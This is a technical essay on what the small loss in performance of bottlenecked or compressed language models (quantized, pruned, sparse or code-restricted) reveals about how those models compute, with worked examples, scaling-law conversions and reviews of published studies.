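# What small performance costs of bottlenecked architectures reveal about model computation

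## What is a bottleneck, and what could its low cost mean?

A bottleneck in a neural network is any constraint that limits what its weights can encode or what its layers can pass on. Examples include rounding a language model's weights to a handful of values, deleting half of the weights, and restricting the signals between layers to a short list of codes. Networks often lose surprisingly little performance under these constraints. This is useful to engineers because smaller models cost less to run. It also interests people who study how networks compute, because a network with few working parts is easier to understand. If simplifying a network barely reduces its performance, the simple version may show how the network worked all along. Whether that inference holds depends on how the constraint came about and how the network changed in response.

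### Weights, layers and loss

A neural network performs a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's variables.

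A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, and their hidden units, called neurons, each produce a single number. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A late layer can read what a much earlier one wrote, so information has many routes from input to output, and blocking one usually leaves others open.

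The usual measure of performance is the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

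A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations rather than a single neuron, so a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was mostly absent, the network represented more than two, using directions that were not at right angles and so interfered with each other somewhat. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It led the researchers to suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one.

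How much language models use superposition is now disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image-model neurons that made the idea popular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, and only in networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress.

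### The families of bottleneck

Some bottlenecks act on the weights. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values (sixteen, at four bits per weight). Pruning sets individual weights, or whole neurons, to zero. A low-rank approximation replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones, so whatever passes through must fit into a few dimensions. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, and its rank-10 approximation holds 20,000.

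Other bottlenecks restrict the activations passed between layers. A sparsity constraint may allow only a few neurons to be active on any one token, or it may allow each neuron only a few connections, which restricts the weights instead. A discrete-code bottleneck replaces a layer's activations with a few entries from a learned list. The strictest is a named-concept bottleneck, in which a person writes down the concepts in advance, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird, and the later layers receive only a score for each.

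### Frozen, retrained and from scratch

The same announcement, that a model still works with a tenth of its parts, can describe three quite different experiments.

In the simplest kind of bottleneck experiment, the researcher constrains a trained network without changing its weights. This is called a frozen constraint. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used one in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They took an open language model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts", and set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those experts to zero on every forward pass. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. Because the weights stay fixed, a small rise in loss under a frozen constraint shows that the remaining parts of the network were sufficient without retraining, at least on the data tested.

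When researchers train a network further after imposing a bottleneck, the network can adapt to it. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) did this with discrete codes in *Codebook Features*, after finding that performance was significantly worse when they kept the language model's own parameters fixed. A small performance loss after such training shows that a network starting from these weights can learn to do the task within the bottleneck's limits, but not that it did the task that way before.

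A bottleneck can be built into a model from the start of training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained this way, the sparsest of which have about one nonzero weight in a thousand. There is no earlier network to draw conclusions about. If the loss is close to that of an ordinary model, the task has a solution that satisfies the constraint, and training can find it. Conclusions about how ordinary models work need separate evidence.

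A large drop in performance is also informative, but what it shows depends on whether the network was retrained. When adding a constraint to a frozen network ruins its performance, the constraint may have removed something essential, or the later layers may have received values unlike any in training. Failure after long retraining is stronger evidence, and suggests that the network had no other way to do the task, or at least none that the training could find.

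### Three explanations of a low cost

The most exciting explanation for a small performance loss is intrinsic sparsity, meaning that the unconstrained network already used only a few of its parts on any given input, in some basis. A basis is a choice of directions along which to measure the activations, and a computation that involves many neurons may involve only a few directions in another basis. If intrinsic sparsity is right, constraining the network with its weights frozen should barely reduce performance when the researcher keeps the right parts, but should ruin it when the researcher keeps the same number at random. Retraining should help little. Whether the parts count as "few" also depends on whether they are measured as a share or a number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models with frozen weights, in which larger models needed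 a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them.

Spare capacity is a less interesting explanation, but it probably always contributes. A network may have more precision or parameters than it needs, whether or not its computation is sparse. Its weights could have more decimal places than the task requires even if every neuron is used on every token. If spare capacity is the explanation, mild rounding or deletion should barely reduce performance even with everything else frozen, and it should not matter much which parts are rounded or deleted. The performance loss should stay small until the spare capacity runs out, then rise steeply. Networks that use more of their capacity after training should tolerate less rounding or deletion.

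The remaining possible explanation is rerouting, in which the network performs the task by a different path or code once the bottleneck blocks the original one. The signs of rerouting are a large performance loss when the bottleneck is added with the weights frozen, a small loss after retraining, and evidence that different parts of the network perform the task afterwards.

These explanations can all be true at once, and rerouting requires some spare capacity for the new path. All three also assume that the bottleneck is as narrow as it looks, which is not always true. In work on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues changed the transformer's activation function to make neurons respond to clearer concepts, which markedly reduced performance. An extra normalization step restored the lost performance, but they came to believe that it did so partly by letting superposed features through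 in small activations. Information that gets past a bottleneck in this way is called leakage, and a bottleneck that leaks can have little effect on performance because it constrains little.

### A network with two paths

A small example shows why the kind of constraint matters. Suppose that every document opens with a label, "French" or "English", and that the text below is always in that language. A network must predict whether the next word is "oui" or "yes". Path A carries the language of the preceding sentence and path B carries the language on the label, each as +1 for French and −1 for English. The network multiplies these signals by weights a and b, adds the results to get z, and gives "oui" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As long as label and text agree, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−(a+b))). It depends only on the sum of the weights, so the network can predict the word using either path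 alone.

Training happens to set a to 4 and b to 0, so the network uses path A and ignores path B. A researcher then closes path A by holding a at zero.

| State of the network | a | b | Probability of the right word | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first trained | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| A closed, weights frozen | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| A closed, then retrained | 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

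With A closed and the weights frozen, the network can only guess. With retraining, it recovers completely. Each training step changes b in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong word. While A was open, that probability was 0.018, so training barely developed B. Closing A raises it to 0.5, about 28 times as high, and b starts to grow immediately.

The network depended entirely on path A before the closure, but retraining returned its loss to the original level. Someone who compared only the loss before the closure with the loss after retraining could easily conclude, wrongly, that A had never mattered. The restored score shows that the task can be done without A, but not whether this network was doing it without A before the closure.

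*Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) reports that deleting 25 to 50 percent of an image classifier's filters (its pattern detectors) at random and then retraining gave the same performance as the best methods of the time for choosing which filters to delete. If those methods had succeeded by finding the filters that the network relied on, random deletion should have done worse. The paper instead attributes the recovery to the networks' plasticity, their ability to adapt during retraining. This counts against treating a good score after retraining as a sign that the deleted filters were idle, although the scores alone cannot show whether the remaining filters took over their work or the network had more filters than it needed.

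Frozen constraints are safer evidence about the original network, but they can mislead too, as a change to the example shows. If training leaves both weights at 4, the loss is about 0.0003 nats. Closing A with everything frozen raises the loss only to 0.018, even though A carried half the signal.

A network can even switch paths with no change to its weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer (replacing its activations to see what depends on them) caused another layer to compensate. In the two-path network, this would correspond to a path B that is inactive while A supplies the answer and takes over when A does not. A frozen test would then find A dispensable, although A supplied the answer on every ordinary input. So a small performance loss in a frozen test shows that the remaining parts are sufficient, but further tests are needed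 to show that the intact network was using them.

### True of which model?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes a model's computation, and not merely its outputs on the data tested. Adding a bottleneck usually creates a second model, and an explanation may be true of one model and false of the other. For example, "It reads the label" is accurate for the retrained two-path network but wrong for the network before the closure, even though the two networks agree on every document in the collection.

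If a French text is mislabelled "English", the original network still gives "oui" a probability of 0.982, while the retrained one gives it 0.018. More generally, *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training dynamics, argues that an explanation that has found a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled changes to the data that break the competing shortcuts, not only on the examples that suggested it.

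A simplified model can fail that requirement even if it passes every test on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets, then reduced the vectors that control their attention to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

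An explanation may also be wrong about the constrained model itself. Researchers commonly prune a constrained model to the few parts that seem to matter for one task, and the pruned version may work differently from the full model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports this problem in some transformers with sparse weights. Even a correct explanation of a model trained to be sparse from the start does not explain ordinary models, so Gao and colleagues trained additional maps to link a sparse model to an existing dense one.

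If a bottleneck reduces a network's performance only slightly, what can we infer about how the network computes? To answer this, we need to know when an explanation drawn from the constrained model is true of that model, and when it is also true of the network before the constraint was added.

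## How large is a small loss in performance?

An inference from a small drop in performance depends on the drop really being small, and a percentage of the total loss is a poor guide to that. Much of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have a loss well above zero, and this floor makes up most of the loss of any good model. More parameters or more training can reduce only the part above the floor, so the rise in loss from a bottleneck is better compared with that part. The 2.9 percent rise that Tigges and colleagues measured would be a larger percentage by that comparison.

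### Converting loss into model size

A scaling law makes the comparison possible. It is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, and its simplest form is

L(N) = E + A/N^a

where N is the number of parameters (nearly all of them weights), E is the floor, and A and a are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Suppose that a bottleneck raises the loss of a model with N parameters by Δ nats. An ordinary model with that same higher loss would have N′ parameters:

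N′ = N × (1 + Δ·N^a/A)^(−1/a)

The gap between N and N′ is the bottleneck's cost, expressed as a cut in model size.

The best-known constants come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Their formula has an extra term for the number of training tokens, D:

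L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If D stays fixed, the data term is the same before and after the cut, and it drops out of the comparison.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the size term is 0.354 nats. A bottleneck that adds 0.05 nats of loss raises it to 0.404, the size term of a model with 0.68 billion parameters, which is about a third smaller. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size term is only 0.083 nats. Adding 0.05 gives 0.133, the size term of a model with 17.6 billion parameters, which is three quarters smaller.

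| Rise in loss (nats) | Equivalent size, starting from 1 billion | Equivalent size, starting from 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 billion (8% smaller) | 50 billion (28% smaller) |
| 0.05 | 0.68 billion (32% smaller) | 17.6 billion (75% smaller) |
| 0.10 | 0.48 billion (52% smaller) | 6.9 billion (90% smaller) |

A 0.05-nat increase in loss is a larger setback for the large model because it has little left to gain from size. The increase is three fifths of the large model's size term, compared with a seventh of the small model's. As a share of total loss, it is 2 to 3 percent for both models, so the percentage doesn't show this difference.

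Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind the 2022 fit from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the reported constants. Their own fit, with a floor of 1.82 and a size term of 482/N^0.348, gives cuts of 31 and 75 percent for 0.05 nats. These are almost the same as before because the mistakes mostly affected the floor and the data term, which cancel here. There was also some doubt about how the original study counted parameters, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the study's key results held under three ways of counting.

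A more serious limitation is that the constants describe one family of models, with one tokenizer and one mixture of training text. They give a rough estimate for other families, and the 70-billion-parameter case also extrapolates beyond the model sizes used in the fit. The conversion is still useful for discrete codes and softmax linear units as well as for compression, though training compute may be the better unit for weight-sparse models.

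### The GPT-4 autoencoder

An early study that used compute as the unit was about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of learned features ("latents"), only a few of which can be active at once. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. They then applied it as a frozen constraint, replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones and letting the rest of GPT-4 run as usual.

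When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced its activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. Yet the autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on the measure used in earlier papers, which compares the increase in loss from the substitution with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss by 5 nats, for example, the missing 1.8 percent would be 0.09 nats. For comparison, the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues suggests that a tenfold cut in compute, starting from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would raise the loss by about 0.08 nats if size and data shrink together.

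The conclusion depends on the measure. Judging by the score of 98.2 percent, the latents seem to account for nearly everything GPT-4 computes at that layer. But if the loss is measured in compute, they seem to account for what a much weaker model could do, and whatever GPT-4 gained from the other nine tenths of its training may be in the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The figure comes from one autoencoder in 2024, so it is not a limit on the method.

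### Forgotten images

Even a well-calibrated average can hide what changed, because a compressed 70-billion-parameter model and an intact 17.6-billion-parameter model may have the same average loss but fail on different inputs.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such differences in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning, removing the smallest weights gradually during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. For every test image they noted the label that each group of 30 gave most often. If the two groups' favourite labels differed, they counted the image as one that pruning had affected. They also tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than accuracy overall. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images,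 they found:

| Networks | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant relative change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68 | – | – |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

Rounding to 16 bits should change almost nothing, so that row serves as a check. It still has 2,019 affected images, so about 2,000 of the images in every row are probably ones on which any two groups of networks might disagree. The 58 classes are also close to the 50 that a 5 percent significance test would flag by chance among 1,000. Light pruning therefore had little detectable effect in this experiment. The effect of 90 percent pruning is clear. Accuracy fell by four points, but the relative accuracy of almost two thirds of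 the classes shifted, and the number of affected images more than doubled.

The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40 percent of them correctly. Eighty-five people who examined a sample judged that 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. They judged that 20 percent of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. Pruning also reduced accuracy more on degraded images than on clean ones. At 90 percent pruning, accuracy fell by about 5 percent of its original value on clean images and by 40 percent on images with one kind of added noise.

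Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks use much of their apparent excess capacity for atypical examples. If so, those weights seem spare only because typical images, which don't need them, dominate the average.

### Answers that flip

Language models show a similar effect without any retraining. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit chat models with quantized copies and counted a "flip" whenever an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but all the schemes except the gentlest flipped many answers, up to 13.6 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, two schemes flipped between 12 and 30 percent of answers.

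Gains nearly balance losses, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because models tend to have a small margin between their first and second choices on questions they get wrong. A little noise therefore changes those answers more often. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of the correct answers and 13.2 percent of the incorrect ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40 percent of those 53 land on the right option, it gains 21 right answers. Accuracy drops by less than a percentage point, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

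Flips show that the compressed model is a different function from the original, but not that it works by a different mechanism, because the same mechanism with some noise added would also flip answers where the top options were nearly tied. Flips matter most for explanations of individual answers, such as why a model chose option B on a given question.

The KL divergence between an original model and its compressed copy is how much higher the copy's loss would be than the original's on text sampled from the original. If compression shifts a model's outputs by a small amount ε, the gap between its top two choices changes in proportion to ε, but the divergence grows in proportion to ε². Halving the divergence therefore removes less than a third of the changes in top choice. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this on 802 compressed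 or perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of tokens on which the top choice changed was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, with a constant of 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a divergence of 0.05 nats, the top choice would therefore change on about 3 to 13 percent of tokens.

Because the constant varies so much, KL figures from different studies are hard to compare. Felicio found that total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, is a better measure. The share of changed choices was typically 1.05 times the total variation, with no constant to fit. When two compressed models came from different settings and their rates of changed choices differed by at least a tenth, ranking them by KL gave the wrong order 11 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for total variation.

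### What goes first

The changes are also fairly predictable. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random (adding noise, zeroing weights, disabling neurons and removing layers), and three were standard compression methods, which make carefully chosen changes. On 16 short-answer tasks, capabilities failed in much the same order under random damage and under compression, with a median correlation of 0.875 within each model. Tasks on which the intact model had small margins failed early. Among facts a model had known, it tended to lose those with rarer answers first.

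If compression methods worked by finding and removing idle parts, we would have little reason to expect the tasks that survive compression to resemble those that survive random damage. The shared order in which tasks fail looks more like the effect of noise reducing each task's margin of safety until the task fails. This fits spare capacity better than intrinsic sparsity as an explanation for the small loss in performance. However, the methods do different amounts of damage at the same level of compression, and careful selection of what to remove may explain that difference.

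The measured loss also depends on the form of the question. As models were compressed, they first lost the ability to write the right answer in a strict template, then the ability to write it at all, while they could still choose it from a list. Many of the failures in strict templates were formatting errors in outputs that still contained the correct answer. A multiple-choice test therefore makes compression look less damaging than a test that requires exact output, even when both cover the same knowledge. Wang and Bagci restrict their claims to short answers because this order did not hold for long tasks, where multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

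### Long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers. If compression gave every token a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, a 20-token output would avoid such a mistake 98 percent of the time, but a 2,000-token output would do so only 14 percent of the time. Real models can correct their mistakes, so the errors may not accumulate this way, but a loss averaged over tokens doesn't show whether they do.

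Mild rounding seems to be safe even for reasoning models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 8-bit weights and activations, or 4-bit weights alone, as lossless settings for these models. It reports larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) also found that 4-bit weights largely preserved accuracy. At 3 bits, one method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, and the average length of its reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 percent on average under the same method.

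In 52 percent of the small model's failures, it had reached the right answer in its working but did not commit to it. Rounding had the greatest effect where the original model was already unsure what to write next. There, the rounded model too often produced words such as "wait" and "but", which open a new line of thought. Making such words less likely reduced these errors by up to 58 percent, without retraining. A large drop in score can therefore overstate what a bottleneck destroyed. The rounded weights still held much of the ability to solve the problems, but the model often failed to stop once it had the answer.

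Removing whole layers is riskier. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score declined only gradually as it lost layers. The model kept most of its ability to benefit from longer reasoning after losing one layer, but that ability collapsed after it lost two or three. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse after losing just one. The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Further training on up to 10,000 worked examples almost eliminated the word-for-word repetition but did not restore the original performance. By the standard set out earlier, failure to recover after retraining is stronger evidence that the layers mattered, but this retraining was brief, and the researchers say a much larger run might succeed. Even so, the gradual decline in MMLU did not show that the layers were redundant.

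Some of the damage from pruning comes from using the wrong text to choose which weights to delete. Researchers usually choose them by running the model on sample prompts. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports much smaller losses when the sample also includes the model's own reasoning. This suggests that which weights seem dispensable depends on what the model is doing when they are chosen.

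A small drop in accuracy on easy problems can also come with much longer reasoning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), one pruned model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, but its reasoning there grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it lost 14 points.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it ranks models identically and is no better at predicting performance on multi-step work. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked them correctly for classification but not for questions that required numerical answers, where one method had the better perplexity but the worse results throughout.

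### What to report

A claim that a bottleneck costs little is much easier to assess when it comes with the following:

- The rise in loss in nats, and the equivalent cut in size or training compute. The scaling law should come from the same family of models where one exists, and the report should say whether the amount of data was held fixed.
- Agreement with the original model on individual examples, measured by total variation or by the share of changed answers. If the constraint involved retraining, two unconstrained training runs should be compared in the same way, since they will disagree with each other to some extent.
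- Separate results for rare facts, unusual examples and small classes.
- Results on inputs unlike the training data, and on at least one task that needs a long chain of steps, with the length of the output as well as the score.

The first of these may be enough for an engineer. Someone who wants to use the constrained model to explain the original needs the others more, because they show on which inputs the two models still behave alike.

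## Why do networks survive having their weights rounded?

Most language models store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16, yet even reasoning models lose little accuracy. Part of the explanation is arithmetic that applies to any long sum. The rest depends on how much information the weights hold and how finely training has tuned them.

### Scale, round, restore

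*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest form of quantization in most of its experiments. The computer divides a group of weights by a common step size Δ, chosen so that the largest weight becomes the largest permitted integer, and rounds each result to the nearest integer. When it needs the weights again, it multiplies the integers by Δ. Four bits allow the integers from −8 to 7, so Δ is the size of the largest weight divided by 7.

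Suppose a neuron has six weights, the largest of which is 0.70. The step is then 0.1. The neuron multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results, which gives a dot product.

| Weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Input | Error in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.06 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | +0.03 |
| −0.54 | −5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.04 |
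| 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | +0.06 |
| −0.26 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

The exact dot product is 2.18, and the rounded one is 2.15. The absolute errors add up to 0.21, but some errors are positive and some are negative, so the total is off by only 0.03, or 1.4 percent.

Cancellation matters more in real layers, which add up thousands of products. A rounding error can be anything from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, and if all values in that range are equally likely, its standard deviation is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. If the errors are also independent, the standard deviation of the error in the whole dot product is

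(Δ/√12) × √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where the x's are the inputs. With 4,096 inputs of size 1, this comes to about 18Δ. If every error had its maximum size and pointed the same way, the total would be 2,048Δ.

An error of 18Δ does the least harm when most of the products have the same sign, because the sum then grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the error grows only with the square root of that number. The relative error is therefore smaller in wider layers. If the signs are random, the sum also grows with the square root, so widening the layer doesn't reduce the relative error. If the largest weight is four times the typical one, the relative error for random signs is about 16 percent at 4 bits and 1 percent at 8 bits.

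A few very large activations can break this scheme. Engineers often round the activations as well as the weights, because chips can then do the whole multiplication in low precision. If the second input in the table were −60 instead of −2, the step for the inputs would be 60/7, or about 8.6, and the other five inputs would all round to zero. At 8 bits the step would be smaller, but those five inputs would still be stored only as integers between −2 and 4. Even if only the weights are rounded, the large input multiplies the error in its own weight. The error in that product grows from 0.06 to 1.8, and no other error is large enough to cancel it.

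Kumar and colleagues found activations harder to round than weights, even when both had the same number of separate step sizes. Training runs with 3-bit activations often diverged, while runs with 3-bit weights remained stable.

One remedy is to give each row of a matrix its own step size. Another is to clip the largest values so that they don't set the step for everything else. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that clipping weights helped below 4 bits but hurt at 4 bits, and that learning the range during training worked best at every precision. Without such changes, performance collapsed at 2 or 3 bits. So a network that fails under one rounding scheme doesn't necessarily need more bits, because another scheme with the same number of bits may work.

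### How much information does a weight hold?

According to the spare-capacity explanation, networks survive rounding because their weights have many more bits than they need. Two studies have estimated how many bits of information a weight can store, each using a different kind of information.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Besides the name, each biography contained 47.6 bits of information, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers used the loss on the words that stated these facts to calculate the minimum number of bits a model must store to predict them that well. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their width and depth. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. This measures usable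 facts, because the models could also answer questions about the biographies after some further training.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits and no pattern to learn. The researchers measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings using the trained model. This total rose as they added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Training may not find the best way to store the strings, so the figure is a lower bound on what the weights could hold.

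The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits is partly due to the tasks, and may also be partly due to the amount of training. A set of strings just large enough to fill that model would have been repeated about 57,000 times in training, while each biographical fact appeared 1,000 times. The number of bits per parameter also varies across other tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment similar to that of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels.

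All these figures are far below 16 bits per parameter, and extra precision seems to add little capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This supports the idea that most of the precision is spare.

A model that stores 2 bits of information per weight may still lose some of it when its weights are rounded to 2 bits, or even to 4. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models after training. At 8 bits, even the fullest models lost almost nothing, but at 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. The facts needed only half of those 4 bits, but training had not stored them in a way that survived the rounding. A capacity estimate therefore shows how much space a better encoding might save, but not how many digits of the existing weights can be dropped.

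### Why longer training makes rounding costlier

If tolerance of rounding measures unused room, it should shrink as a model learns more. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training language models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then rounding their weights. The rise in loss, δ, roughly followed

δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits left and C is a constant. By this formula, removing one more bit multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as much training data multiplies it by 3.2, and ten times as many parameters divides it by 2.2. The researchers caution that the numbers depend on their setup, but the same trend appeared with all three rounding methods they tried.

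More training also improves the unrounded model, so at first the rounded model improves too. Past a certain point, the damage from rounding grows faster than this improvement, and extra data makes the rounded model worse. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) tested several families of open models, including Llama and Qwen, and also reports that rounding does more damage to fully trained models than to undertrained ones.

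Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same amount of rounding destroys more of it. That would fit the spare-capacity explanation, but there is evidence that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also matters. It usually falls towards the end of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in open models the damage from rounding rises abruptly as the learning rate falls, however much data the model has seen. The paper attributes most of the apparent effect of data to the learning-rate settings in the earlier experiments.

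Kumar and colleagues checked one alternative schedule on their smallest model and found the same trend with the amount of training data, but the learning rate fell in that schedule too, so the check is inconclusive. If tolerance to rounding can change sharply in a short final phase of training, it probably depends on how finely training has tuned the weights as well as on how much they store.

Models trained in low precision are a harder case for the idea that tolerance measures unused room. Kumar and colleagues found that training with P-bit weights raises the loss about as much as reducing the number of parameters from N to

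N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a constant. By this formula, a model trained in low precision has less room than an ordinary one, so further rounding should hurt it more. In fact it hurt less. Training with rounding noise had apparently produced weights that could withstand more of it. The tolerance came from how the model was trained, not from having more room to spare.

The effective number of parameters also shouldn't be taken too literally. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula for training at very low precision, but Kumar and colleagues found that a formula that reduces the amount of data instead fitted their results only somewhat less well. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies a much simpler model and derives that rounding reduces the effective amount of data and adds a separate error. Neither formula implies that rounding switches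 off particular weights.

### Flat directions in the loss

A geometric picture explains how both the amount a network stores and the fineness of its tuning could affect whether it survives rounding. The network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each point has a loss. Rounding moves the network to a nearby point on a grid. If the region of low loss around the original point is wide, even a coarse grid is likely to have a point inside it.

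In the earlier two-path network, the loss depended only on the sum of the weights a and b, so moving from a = 4 and b = 0 to a = 3 and b = 1 leaves the training loss unchanged. The low-loss region is a long valley, and the weights need to be precise only in the direction across it.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this picture into a formula. They consider the volume of the region around a trained network in which the loss rises by no more than ε. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is a number called the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises in every direction, as in a bowl, λ is half the number of weights, d. Flat directions make λ smaller. Matching the size of a grid cell to the volume of the region gives

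bits needed per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

For two weights and a loss tolerance of 1/256, a bowl-shaped loss requires about 4 bits per weight, while a valley with one flat direction requires about 2 on average.

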